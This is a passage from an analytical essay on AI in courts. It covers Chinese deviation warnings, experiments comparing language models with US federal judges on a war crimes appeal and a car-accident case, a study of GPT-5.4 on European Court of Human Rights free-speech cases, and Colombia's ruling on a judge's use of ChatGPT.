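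Another objection is that the software stops case law from developing. Case law often changes because one judge departs from the usual result and others later agree. The Rotterdam judges departed from settled case law when they reduced childcare benefit repayments in 2013 and 2014, and the highest Dutch administrative court abandoned that case law five years later. A deviation warning would have flagged their judgments as errors.

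Warnings can also become stricter without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose judges' average sentences for theft have a standard deviation of four months, and the court flags any judge more than two standard deviations from the overall average. The court would not flag a judge who averages six months below it. If the warnings make judges' sentences more alike and the standard deviation falls to two months, the limit falls from eight months to four. The court would then flag the same judge, even if that judge's sentencing had not changed.

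Wu Yuhao answers that the collective experience of judges is not fixed. For example, sentencing guidelines let judges increase a repeat offender's sentence by 10% to 40%. If crime falls and most judges move towards 10%, a judge who still adds 40% will stand out, and the comparison will have helped the law adapt to the fall in crime. This works if many judges change gradually and at the same time, but less well for the first judge to depart from the usual result, who is most likely to receive a warning.

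The Supreme People's Court can still change the direction of case law by choosing new cases for other courts to follow. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, the court issued or helped to issue nearly two dozen groups of model cases in the last two months of 2025, and its president prefers to convey judicial policy in this way. Similar-case software can spread such changes quickly. Chinese case law can therefore still develop, but change comes increasingly from above, and lower courts have less room to try something different. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, an article on court management, Fan Chuanming (樊传明, 2025) sees a risk that consistency with policy will replace coherence of legal principle.

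### Giving reasons for a departure

Defenders of warnings can reply that a judge who receives an alert could be asked to give reasons without having to change the judgment. The woman's judge would write two sentences about the hospital bill and keep the six months, while a judge who had overlooked her confession would notice the mistake. A judge who had taken a bribe would struggle to explain the judgment. Justice Abrahamson's proposal in Loomis, that judges should discuss a risk score on the record, relied on the same idea.

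Abrahamson wanted those reasons in the court record, where the defendant could read them and an appeal court could review them. In the practice Luo describes, the judge explains the departure to the court's leadership before issuing the judgment. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, find this difference throughout the two systems. Transparency in common law courts helps the parties contest a decision, whereas in China it makes the judge's work visible to supervisors. Defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system and often do not know that prosecutors have used it.

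Litigants who find similar cases themselves get reasons less often. In published judgments up to the end of 2021 that mentioned a similar-case search, courts did not respond to the point about 85% of the time. A judge may therefore have to explain to a court president why a sentence differs from earlier ones without having to explain it to the defendant.

The supervisor also influences the judge's career. Fan's *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (2025) describes how supervision by court presidents and division heads links the quality and efficiency of judges' work to personnel management. Another of his articles, *被敞视的法官* (2025), argues that digital systems let supervisors follow a case throughout, and that standardised assessments push judges towards uniformity in form. Judges have to explain a sentence only if it departs from the usual one. The explanation takes time and the departure risks a poor assessment,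 so even a well-founded departure may not seem worth the trouble. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province told Luo that their drafting platform offered "multiple-choice justice".

This pressure differs from automation bias because a judge may know that the comparison is poor and still follow it, so training her to question the software would help little. Wu and Lin suggest having judges form a view before they consult the system and giving the defence access to it. Putting the explanation for a departure in the judgment itself would go further, since the parties could then challenge it on appeal. But Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, argue that critics are wrong to assume that closer control of judges is an unintended side effect. Chinese policy treats consistency as part of fairness and preserves the party-state's ability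 to intervene. Moving scrutiny from supervisors to the parties would therefore give up something the authorities want from the software.

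## Language models and judges given the same cases: the Chicago experiments

The deviation warnings in Chinese courts compare judges who decided different cases, so a difference between two sentences may come from the cases as much as from the judges. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran avoided this problem by giving language models the same cases that American federal judges had decided in earlier experiments. The best models applied the law far more consistently than the judges, but Posner and Saran doubt that this makes the models better judges.

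Their doubt comes from an old dispute about how judges should decide cases. Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or how desirable the outcome is. Legal realists say judges also respond to morality, policy and the people in front of them, and many think good judges should.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) adapted a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military chief had supported another army, which committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The main question on appeal was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

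The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier appeal decision that did not require specific direction, which favoured affirming the conviction, while the others read one that did require it, which favoured reversing. Neither precedent was binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

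Among the 31 federal judges who took part, the precedent had no detectable effect, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools and found that they responded to the precedent but not to the defendant.

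Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then ran the case on GPT-4o, at the time OpenAI's most advanced model, 25 times in each of the four conditions. They told it to act as an appeals judge and explain its decision in a paragraph. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. It received the agreed facts, the statute and both sides' briefs in full. The published comparisons imply the following shares of decisions affirming the conviction:

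| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The largest gap is in the first row, where GPT-4o affirmed every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. In the other three conditions the model and the judges were at most 16 points apart.

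The judges' strangest results are also in the first row. The judges upheld Horvat's conviction in 40% of cases when the precedent was against him and in 83% when it supported him. Sympathy cannot explain this, since a judge who felt sorry for Horvat could free him more easily when the precedent was on his side. With only about eight judges in each condition, chance may explain much of the difference. There is better evidence that precedent has a weak influence. *Judges in the Lab* describes a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, in which the effect of precedent was barely detectable.

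GPT-4o was also less formalist than the 100% figure suggests. The precedent influenced its decisions, but when the precedent favoured reversal, it still affirmed in 76% of runs. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

### What the written reasons left out

The judges and students also wrote short explanations. Neither they nor GPT-4o mentioned sympathy. The judges wrote about precedent, the statute and occasionally policy, so anyone who read only their reasons would have taken them for formalists. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, and never discussed policy. The students discussed policy in 63% of theirs, so their reasoning was less formalist than their results.

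The defendant's influence on the judges is a problem for the narrower reading of reconstructable reasoning, which requires only that others can check the stated grounds. A judgment freeing Horvat could have passed that check even if the same judge would have upheld Vuković's conviction on the same law. Researchers detected the influence only by comparing many judges who had read different versions of the file, and the judges themselves may not have noticed it.

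Three of the 31 judges also reversed the conviction although their reasons supported affirming it. Spamann and Klöhn corrected the data for this, and Posner and Saran used the corrected version. GPT-4o made no such mistake, but the judges had only an hour to work on a very long file.

### Asking the model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one, they told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. In its explanations, GPT-4o acknowledged Horvat's reconciliation work but treated it as irrelevant to his guilt. The defendant still made no significant difference to the outcome, and the effect of the precedent disappeared.

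The researchers also asked the model to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to affirm, regardless of the precedent or the defendant.

Another attempt used a classic article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a murder case. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would affirm Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide Horvat's case itself using each philosophy, it affirmed every time. As a "realist", it gave policy reasons for following the precedent, whereas a realist judge would at least have considered whether policy justified departing from it.

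Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt. When the model assessed the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of a judge, it became more likely to approve the conviction if the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards human behaviour, although the judges had leaned the other way. The model's explanations again did not mention sympathy, so readers could not have known from them that a small change in its assigned role had changed what influenced the result.

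Posner and Saran offer two possible reasons for the model's formalism. The model may have learned it from texts in which judges say they only apply the law, and its developers may have trained it to respect legal rules. Both are speculation, since the experiment did not examine the model's training.

### Other models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times, using six other models and different settings for randomness. In 12 of these repetitions the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were both runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

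Eight repetitions used models that could process the entire file. The defendant's character had an effect in four of them, once in the opposite direction to its effect on the judges. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the subtle cues about the defendant. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their design, because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

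Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the strictest and showed no sympathy effect. Its affirmance rates differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33. Gaps this large suggest that, unlike GPT-4o, it nearly always reversed when the precedent favoured reversal.

The 25 runs per condition are weaker evidence than decisions from 25 judges would be, because they repeat one model with some randomness and do not sample different people. All of these results also concern a single, unusual case, so Posner and Saran turned to a more ordinary dispute.

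### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the full amount, while Kansas law, as the file presented it, capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied.

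Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court and had to follow a rule, which was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota and had to follow a standard, which leaves more to the court's judgement. It told them to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time, because South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the parties' shared home state in two earlier cases. The parties never lived in the state where the accident happened, so the rule and the standard led to opposite answers. The experiment also varied which party deserved more sympathy, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

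Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the complete file to OpenAI's GPT-5 25 times in each of the eight conditions. GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%).

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both lived in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both lived in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Expected: Kansas law, with the cap. 3 of 5 judges chose it | Expected: Nebraska law, no cap. 7 of 8 judges chose it |
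| South Dakota (standard) | Expected: Nebraska law, no cap. 16 of 25 judges chose it | Expected: Kansas law, with the cap. 6 of 23 judges chose it |

The 52% figure largely reflects South Dakota, where 48 of the 61 judges sat and only 22 of them gave the expected answer. In Wyoming, 10 of 13 did. There were too few judges for a firm comparison, and Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards. Sympathy affected neither the judges nor GPT-5, so the second experiment does not support the idea that judges generally favour people they like.

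Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%. Two models scored 50%, just below the judges. One of them, GPT-4.1, chose the parties' home state every time, which was the expected answer in the South Dakota runs and the wrong one in the Wyoming runs. A Wyoming court that relied on it would have treated all litigants alike while misapplying the law to them.

Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and as of early December 2026 no replication with the newer models seems to have appeared. In the two experiments, the more advanced models' decisions were generally more strictly formalist.

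### Error, bias or attention to the case

Some of the judges' departures were mistakes. In South Dakota, 26 judges chose the unexpected law, and 14 of them wrote that the parties lived in different states. That was true by the time of the trial, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. In a real case, the judges would have had more time, and clerks and colleagues to catch the mistake. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 unexpected decisions. GPT-5 did better on this kind of point, and Posner and Saran found no errors in its explanations.

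The war crimes case looks more like bias. Horvat's work for reconciliation came after the war and does not show whether he had directed his support towards the crimes. A judge might argue that a remorseful man probably never intended them, but no judge wrote that. The two defendants also differed in nationality, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Horvat's remorse from the effect of his being a Croat and not a Serb, and few realists would defend a decision based on nationality.

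The best defence of the judges concerns the cap on damages. When the expected answer gave Parker the full amount, 23 of 33 judges chose it. When it capped her damages, only 9 of 28 did. The file described her injuries in gruesome detail, and Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny her two-thirds of what a court had found she was owed. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

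This explanation has weaknesses too. Klerman and Spamann found no statistically significant difference of this kind, and nine South Dakota judges imposed the cap although the expected answer would have spared Parker from it.

It is also unclear whether the South Dakota judges departed from the law. Posner and Saran point out that the standard lists several relevant facts, including where the injury happened, and lets courts depart from the home state's law for various reasons. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If the standard permits that, the judge was using discretion, and the gap between judges and models is smaller than the scores of 52% and 100% suggest. In that case, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows only that it always applied Klerman and Spamann's reading of the standard.

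For committed formalists, the results are a reason to favour AI judges. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that to be consistent, textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of the law as written, must welcome AI judges. He imagines a country where people can ask the official model for an advisory opinion before they act. Someone planning a business could then learn how the court would apply the law to it.

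Posner and Saran reply that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as the law students did, and that few people think students are better judges than professionals. They conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals. But experienced judges may be better overall and still have picked up a bad habit that students lack, which weakens the argument. The argument also fits newer models less well, since Gemini 3 Pro's decisions were far from the students' too.

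Their broader argument is more persuasive. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and judges who sometimes bend a rule can prevent results that the public would find absurd or cruel. The Rotterdam judges tried to do this when they reduced childcare benefit repayments, whereas a model that followed settled case law would have required the full sum.

But the Rotterdam judges explained what they were doing, so the higher court could respond. Two of the Wyoming judges also explained their refusal to apply the cap, citing a public policy exception that an appeal court could accept or reject. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who avoided the cap when the expected answer was to apply it mentioned the cap in their reasons. If concern for Parker moved them, they hid the part of their thinking that most needed checking. A realist who believes that judges should sometimes depart from a rule can still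 object to such concealment. GPT-4o's decisions were more transparent in one respect, since a third of its unexpected decisions in the same situation cited the absence of a cap in Nebraska.

### Fitness for a judge's chambers

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". They say supporters have not shown that the models give stable answers or that those answers measure what a court needs to know.

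When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs of the war crimes appeal with the same settings, 24 of the outcomes changed. GPT-5's results weaken the objection that models are unstable, at least for cases like Parker's. It gave the expected answer in every run, and did so again after Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to tell it that it was part of an experiment.

GPT-5's answers may be less stable outside the experiment. There, it received a file with findings of fact, arguments from both sides and the full text of every source. A judge who types a question into a chatbot supplies much less and chooses the wording. In a *University of Colorado Law Review* article on constitutional interpretation, Coan and Surden (2025) found, as others have, that answers depend on how the user frames the question.

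Some evidence that models are simply incompetent is also dated. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time, and the examiners warned that one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models may not do as badly, given GPT-5's results a short time later, although those were on different tasks.

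Better scores do less to close the second gap. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that people accept a judgment because a judge has worked from the legal materials to a conclusion, whereas a model can produce a convincing opinion without that work. The Chicago experiments cannot settle this because they compare outcomes and explanations, not how the model arrived at them. They do weaken the contrast with human judges, whose opinions in the war crimes case also left out something that apparently affected the result. That omission is a reason to be more suspicious of judges' opinions, but it is not a reason to trust the model's.

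Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to the claim that language models make legal interpretation objective. They respond to judges such as Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who suggested consulting models about the ordinary meaning of words in a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers to questions about ordinary meaning matched people's answers only moderately at best, though newer models may do better.

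Pruss and Allen assume that a model could predict very accurately what ordinary people think a word means, but they object to what judges would do with the prediction. Whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a baby stroller depends partly on what harm the ban is meant to prevent. A judge who asks a model still has to decide how to phrase the question and how much weight to give the answer. Even a perfect estimate of popular opinion would lack the authority of a law that elected representatives had passed.

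The South Dakota cases raise the same difficulty, but for a whole decision rather than the meaning of one word. Klerman and Spamann had to decide that the parties' home mattered more than the place of the accident before anyone could mark GPT-5's answers as correct. A newer model might match that choice just as closely, but its score would not show that the choice was right.

Posner and Saran would consider AI decisions only in low-stakes disputes where a rule applies mechanically, society agrees that it should, and human judges can review the result. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, they also doubt there are many cases in which strict application of the rules is desirable. Neither of their experiments required a model to balance a right against a public aim, so GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle proportionality.

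## A language model tested on free-speech cases from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In free-speech cases, it usually has to weigh a person's freedom of expression against an aim such as public safety, a kind of weighing that the Chicago experiments left out. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 of these cases at the University of Copenhagen and used them to test GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released that March. Law students graded the model's reasoning separately from its predictions. The model went through the right legal steps almost every time, but it predicted outcomes hardly better than someone who always answered "violation".

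### The four questions under Article 10

Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. When someone complains of a restriction, the Court asks four questions in order.

1. **Interference.** Did the state restrict the person's expression or access to information? If not, there is no violation.
2. **Legal basis.** Did domestic law provide for the restriction, clearly enough for people to foresee it? If not, the state has violated Article 10.
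3. **Legitimate aim.** Did the restriction serve an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting other people's reputation? If not, there is a violation.
4. **Necessity in a democratic society.** Did the restriction meet a pressing social need, did the authorities give relevant and sufficient reasons, and was the restriction proportionate to its aim?

The fourth question combines the suitability, necessity and balancing steps of the proportionality test, which the Court does not always separate. The Court also allows national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, partly because they know local conditions better. The margin is narrow for political speech and wider for commercial speech. If the national courts have weighed the interests by the Court's own criteria, the Court needs strong reasons to replace their view with its own.

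### A prisoner's internet printouts

*Tergek v. Türkiye*, one of the 30 cases, shows how important the fourth question is. Abdül Samed Tergek was in prison for belonging to an organisation that Turkey classes as terrorist. In December 2018 his wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet, a handwritten note and four pictures. The prison gave him the note and the pictures but kept the printouts. Tergek said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material on real-estate management, which he was studying. The prison's disciplinary board relied on an earlier decision about the general risks of giving prisoners internet printouts, and did not discuss what these printouts contained.

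Two months earlier, the prison had also withheld 31 printed pages that Tergek's sister had sent him. A Turkish judge ruled that it should not have done so without assessing their contents, and Tergek received them a year late. In *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that this ruling had remedied the problem, so it examined only the printouts from his wife.

The Court dealt with the first three questions in a few sentences. The refusal interfered with Tergek's right to receive information, neither side disputed that it had a legal basis, and it served national security and the prevention of disorder and crime.

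On necessity, the majority relied heavily on an earlier judgment of Turkey's Constitutional Court, which had held that checking photocopies by the same criteria as books would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and courts. The majority agreed that large volumes of printouts could overwhelm prison staff. Publishers and regulators typically vet books before publication, but nobody had vetted the printouts, so they might carry hidden messages. Prisoners could also get reading material in other ways, such as from the prison library. The majority added that a general rule can be more practical than examining each case, which may cause delay, expense and arbitrary results. The Court found no violation, by four votes to three.

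The three dissenting judges objected that the ban covered every prisoner and every printout, with no exception for health or education. They accepted that staff workload was relevant but found no evidence that the Turkish legislature or courts had weighed it against prisoners' right to information. They also seriously doubted the ban's legal basis, because the statute the authorities cited does not mention printouts.

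In *Procedural and substantive deference*, Ní Chinnéide (2025) finds the dissent convincing. She points out that the prison would presumably have allowed handwritten diagrams of the same exercises, which are no easier to check. She also thinks a ban limited to high-risk prisoners could have worked.

All seven judges asked the same four questions about the same file. Like the weight formula, the questions showed where the judges disagreed but did not settle the disagreement. The outcome may also change. In September 2025, a panel sent the case to the Court's 17-judge Grand Chamber (*Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber*, 2025), where it was still pending in mid-2026 (*Cases pending before the Grand Chamber*).

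### How the researchers tested GPT-5.4

For each case, Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law from the published judgment, about 5,000 words on average, without the Court's reasoning. The model had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court had found a violation. It also received the application numbers of the precedents that the Court had cited, but not their text. The researchers compared three prompts:

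- The basic prompt asked for an assessment by the Court's standards but did not explain the steps.
- The expert prompt set out the four questions and the consequence of each answer.
- The guide prompt had the model derive a method from the Court's official guide to Article 10 and then apply it.

Three senior law students compared the answers with the Court's own reasoning. They noted whether each of the four steps was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They rated answers to 22 of the 30 cases and always saw the answers from two prompts side by side. The Court had found a violation in 17 of those 22.

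| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness (0–5) | Conciseness (1–5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.96 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 18 of 22 (0.82) |
| Expert | 1.00 | 4.45 | 4.38 | 17 of 22 (0.77) |
| Guide | 0.99 | 4.22 | 4.10 | 17 of 22 (0.77) |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | – | 17 of 22 (0.77) |

GPT-5.4 mostly followed the test without help. With the basic prompt, it most often missed the legal basis, which the students could not find in about one answer in ten. They rated necessity as the weakest step under all three prompts. The model did not invent any references to the facts, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case where the Court cited about 13, which suggests that it had trouble selecting the most important facts.

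The students' ratings are better evidence about the prompts than about individual answers. All three students put the expert prompt first and the basic prompt last. Their scores on the five-point scales were within one point of each other about nine times in ten, but agreement corrected for chance was only about 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raina and colleagues explain that almost all the scores were high, so the students would often have agreed by accident. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that the scores are weak evidence of which of two decent answers was better.

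The researchers also had three newer language models grade the answers. The models' scores agreed with one another more than the students' did, but correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are consistent but cannot replace people. The students' inconsistency probably explains part of the weak correlation, since no grader could closely match such noisy scores. The models also rated the hardest step, the necessity analysis, more generously than the students did.

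### Better reasoning without better predictions

The expert prompt raised comprehensiveness by half a point, but accuracy stayed at a level a person could have reached without reading the files. One reason is that the prompt listed the questions GPT-5.4 should address, and the students graded how fully it answered them. The prompt gave no guidance on how much a prison's workload should count against a prisoner's access to physiotherapy exercises, which determines the outcome in a case like Tergek's.

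The sample also left little room for improvement, since always answering "violation" would have been right in 17 cases. To beat that score, a prompt had to help the model recognise some of the five justified restrictions without making it miss as many violations. The basic prompt led by only one case, which does not show that expert advice made predictions worse. Raina and colleagues list a bias towards predicting violations among the model's recurring errors, but a score of 17 does not prove that the model always said "violation". It could also have recognised two justified restrictions and missed two violations.

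The quality of an answer also showed almost no relationship to whether its prediction was right. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. It is plausible that quality and correctness are largely separate, because a dissenting judge can reason well and still be outvoted. But there were few wrong predictions to compare, and the ratings were noisy enough that they could hide a real relationship.

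The published expert prompt also has an odd final instruction, which tells the model to predict a violation if the restriction can be defended as necessary. This reverses the legal test. If the researchers used that wording, GPT-5.4 evidently did not follow it, since doing so would have made most of its predictions wrong. In Tergek's case, it classified the restriction as unnecessary and predicted a violation, as the law requires.

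### Whether the analysis was shallow

Raina and colleagues describe the answers as "structurally complete but substantively shallow". The scores clearly support "structurally complete", but they fit "substantively shallow" less well, because two of the three prompts averaged above 4, which the researchers label "good". However, a high average over four steps can include a low score on one of them. An answer that scored 4.8 on each of the first three steps and 3.4 on necessity would average 4.45, the same as the expert prompt. The evidence for "shallow" therefore comes from the students' lower ratings for necessity and the researchers' reading of particular answers, especially those on Tergek.

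GPT-5.4 predicted a violation in Tergek's case under all three prompts. The two answers that the researchers discuss, from the basic and expert prompts, each scored 2 out of 5 on necessity, even though they resemble the dissent. Their objections were that the prison had refused a whole category of documents without reading them, that the material served health and education, and that the Constitutional Court had dismissed the complaint with a stock formula. If the Grand Chamber finds a violation, all three predictions will be correct, although a model that always answered "violation" would also be correct.

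Some of the researchers' criticism is therefore too harsh. They say the Court always reaches a firm conclusion, and they fault the expert-prompt answer for calling the legal basis doubtful and then moving on. The three dissenting judges did much the same, stating their doubts and then deciding the case on necessity. The researchers also say the model relied on a Turkish judge's finding that the Constitutional Court had overturned. According to the Strasbourg judgment, that finding concerned the sister's printouts and still stood. The model's mistake was using it as evidence about the wife's printouts, which another decision covered.

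*The role of artificial intelligence in constitutional adjudication* argues that balancing involves value judgements that cannot be reduced to technical operations. If so, disagreeing with four of the seven judges does not show that a model weighed badly. A more useful test is whether it considered both sides, and GPT-5.4 did not. None of its three answers mentions the burden on prison staff, the main argument for the ban. The dissenting judges also rejected the ban, but only after considering that burden. Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the Court's tacit understanding of how a prison works, but the facts it received explicitly included the Constitutional Court's statement about the unreasonable burden.

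The model also misused a precedent. All three answers cite *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* to support requiring an individual assessment. The majority cited it for nearly the opposite point, that a general rule can be more practical than deciding case by case. GPT-5.4 was given only the application number, so it had to rely on whatever it had learned about the case in training. A judge who read the draft without looking up the precedent would have taken it as support for the wrong proposition.

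GPT-4, an earlier model, had a similar weakness. *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (2024) tested it on bioethics cases from Italy's Constitutional Court and found that it tended to side with the applicants and often overlooked competing values. An official who used a draft from such a model in the expulsion case might get a sympathetic account of the family's loss and too little about the danger to the public.

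### Differences from a real case

The researchers spared GPT-5.4 much of the work that comes before the weighing. A judge has to decide what happened, but the model received facts that the Court had already settled and summarised after hearing both sides. It also received a list of precedents, so it did not have to search for them and had some indication of which issues the Court considered important.

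In other ways the task was harder than the Court's. The model's input left out the parties' arguments, so it didn't show that nobody disputed the legal basis in Tergek's case. Courts often save time by accepting what the parties agree on. Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023) classified the reasoning in 373 Strasbourg judgments in *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, and gave this kind of argument its own category.

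About half of the 30 cases date from before GPT-5.4's training cutoff, so its training data may include some of the judgments. The judgment in Tergek's case came out four months before the cutoff, but the model apparently did not recall it, since it predicted the opposite result. All the cases concern a single article of the Convention. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models, so the results probably understate what the best current models can do, though nobody seems to have repeated the test with them.

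The students could grade only the text that the model displayed. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of internal reasoning per case, compared with about 960 to 1,340 in the displayed answer. OpenAI does not release the internal reasoning, and with the basic prompt the short summary it can provide was empty half the time. GPT-5.4 may have considered the prison's workload in its internal reasoning and left it out of the answer, but a judge reading the answer would not know that.

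### Other tests of proportionality reasoning

Giving a model more legal material may help more than giving it a list of steps. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested seven models on 13 Strasbourg cases about freedom of assembly, which raise similar questions of proportionality. In some versions, software searched the Court's guide for passages relevant to the case or used a map of how the legal concepts relate. These additions brought the models' outcomes and reasons significantly closer to the Court's. The Copenhagen guide prompt had no such effect on predictions, perhaps because it reduced the guide to a general method instead of selecting passages for each case. But Engel and colleagues used a language model to compare the reasons with the Court's, the kind of grading that Raina and colleagues warn against.

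*Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested 19 models on some 196,000 items of constitutional reasoning. The models labelled fewer than 70% correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the reasoning heavily influenced their answers. They included GPT-4o, which was already old by then, so the figure is a poor guide to the best current systems.

*You Are Orthos* (Gradoni and Magnini, 2026) describes Orthos, a system for disputes between social media users and platforms, for example over a deleted post. It uses a model to draft two rulings from the same facts, one for the user and one for the platform. Both follow Alexy's version of the proportionality test, and a person then decides which is more persuasive.

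In an early trial, ChatGPT-5 used the vocabulary of the proportionality test but got its logic wrong. When it ruled for the user, it found that deleting the post was unsuitable and added that the deletion would fail the later steps even if it were suitable. That is sound, because failing one step is enough to make a deletion disproportionate. The model then wrongly used the same "even if" structure when it ruled for the platform, although a deletion must pass every step to be justified. Gradoni and Magnini then tested GPT-5.2 on 45 real disputes.

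Drafting both rulings would address the fault in GPT-5.4's answers on Tergek more directly than a longer list of steps. A draft defending the prison would have had to rely largely on the staff's workload, which the judge could then have compared with the harm to Tergek. The judge would still have to check the precedents in each draft, since both drafts could misuse the same case to support opposite conclusions.

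## Colombia's ChatGPT ruling and the limits courts have set for judges

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked it about a case he was deciding and copied the answers into his judgment. His use of it led to *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), in which Colombia's Constitutional Court largely upheld his decision but criticised how he had used the tool. The Court also set rules for every judge in the country, which allow AI to help judges but not to replace them. That distinction is hard to apply even to summarising what a witness said.

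### A boy's therapy fees

The Court calls the boy Emilio and his mother Blanca to protect their identities. Emilio has autism and needs psychological, occupational and speech therapy. Blanca, a single mother without steady work, asked his health insurer to exempt him from fees and to pay for transport. She said she could sometimes take him on foot, but he often refused to walk because of his condition. The insurer replied that the exemption did not apply because autism was not strictly a mental disability.

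Blanca brought a *tutela*, a fast legal action through which anyone can ask a court to protect their fundamental rights. A municipal judge ruled in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed. The Cartagena judge cited an earlier Constitutional Court ruling about another autistic boy. He found that the insurer had not disproved Blanca's claim that she could not afford the fees, and that the fees were therefore a barrier to health care.

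He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and quoted four questions and ChatGPT's answers. In March 2024 the Court's staff put three of these questions to the same version, ChatGPT 3.5, and accidentally left out the fourth.

| The judge's question | Answer in his judgment | Answer to the Court's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic minor exempt from fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It depends on the country |
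| Should courts grant *tutela* claims in these cases? | Probably, if the fees affect the child's right to health, but every case is unique | It depends on the country's laws and the circumstances |
| Is charging the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases, especially for people with little money | Not asked |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes | It could not consult case law, but courts in many countries had |

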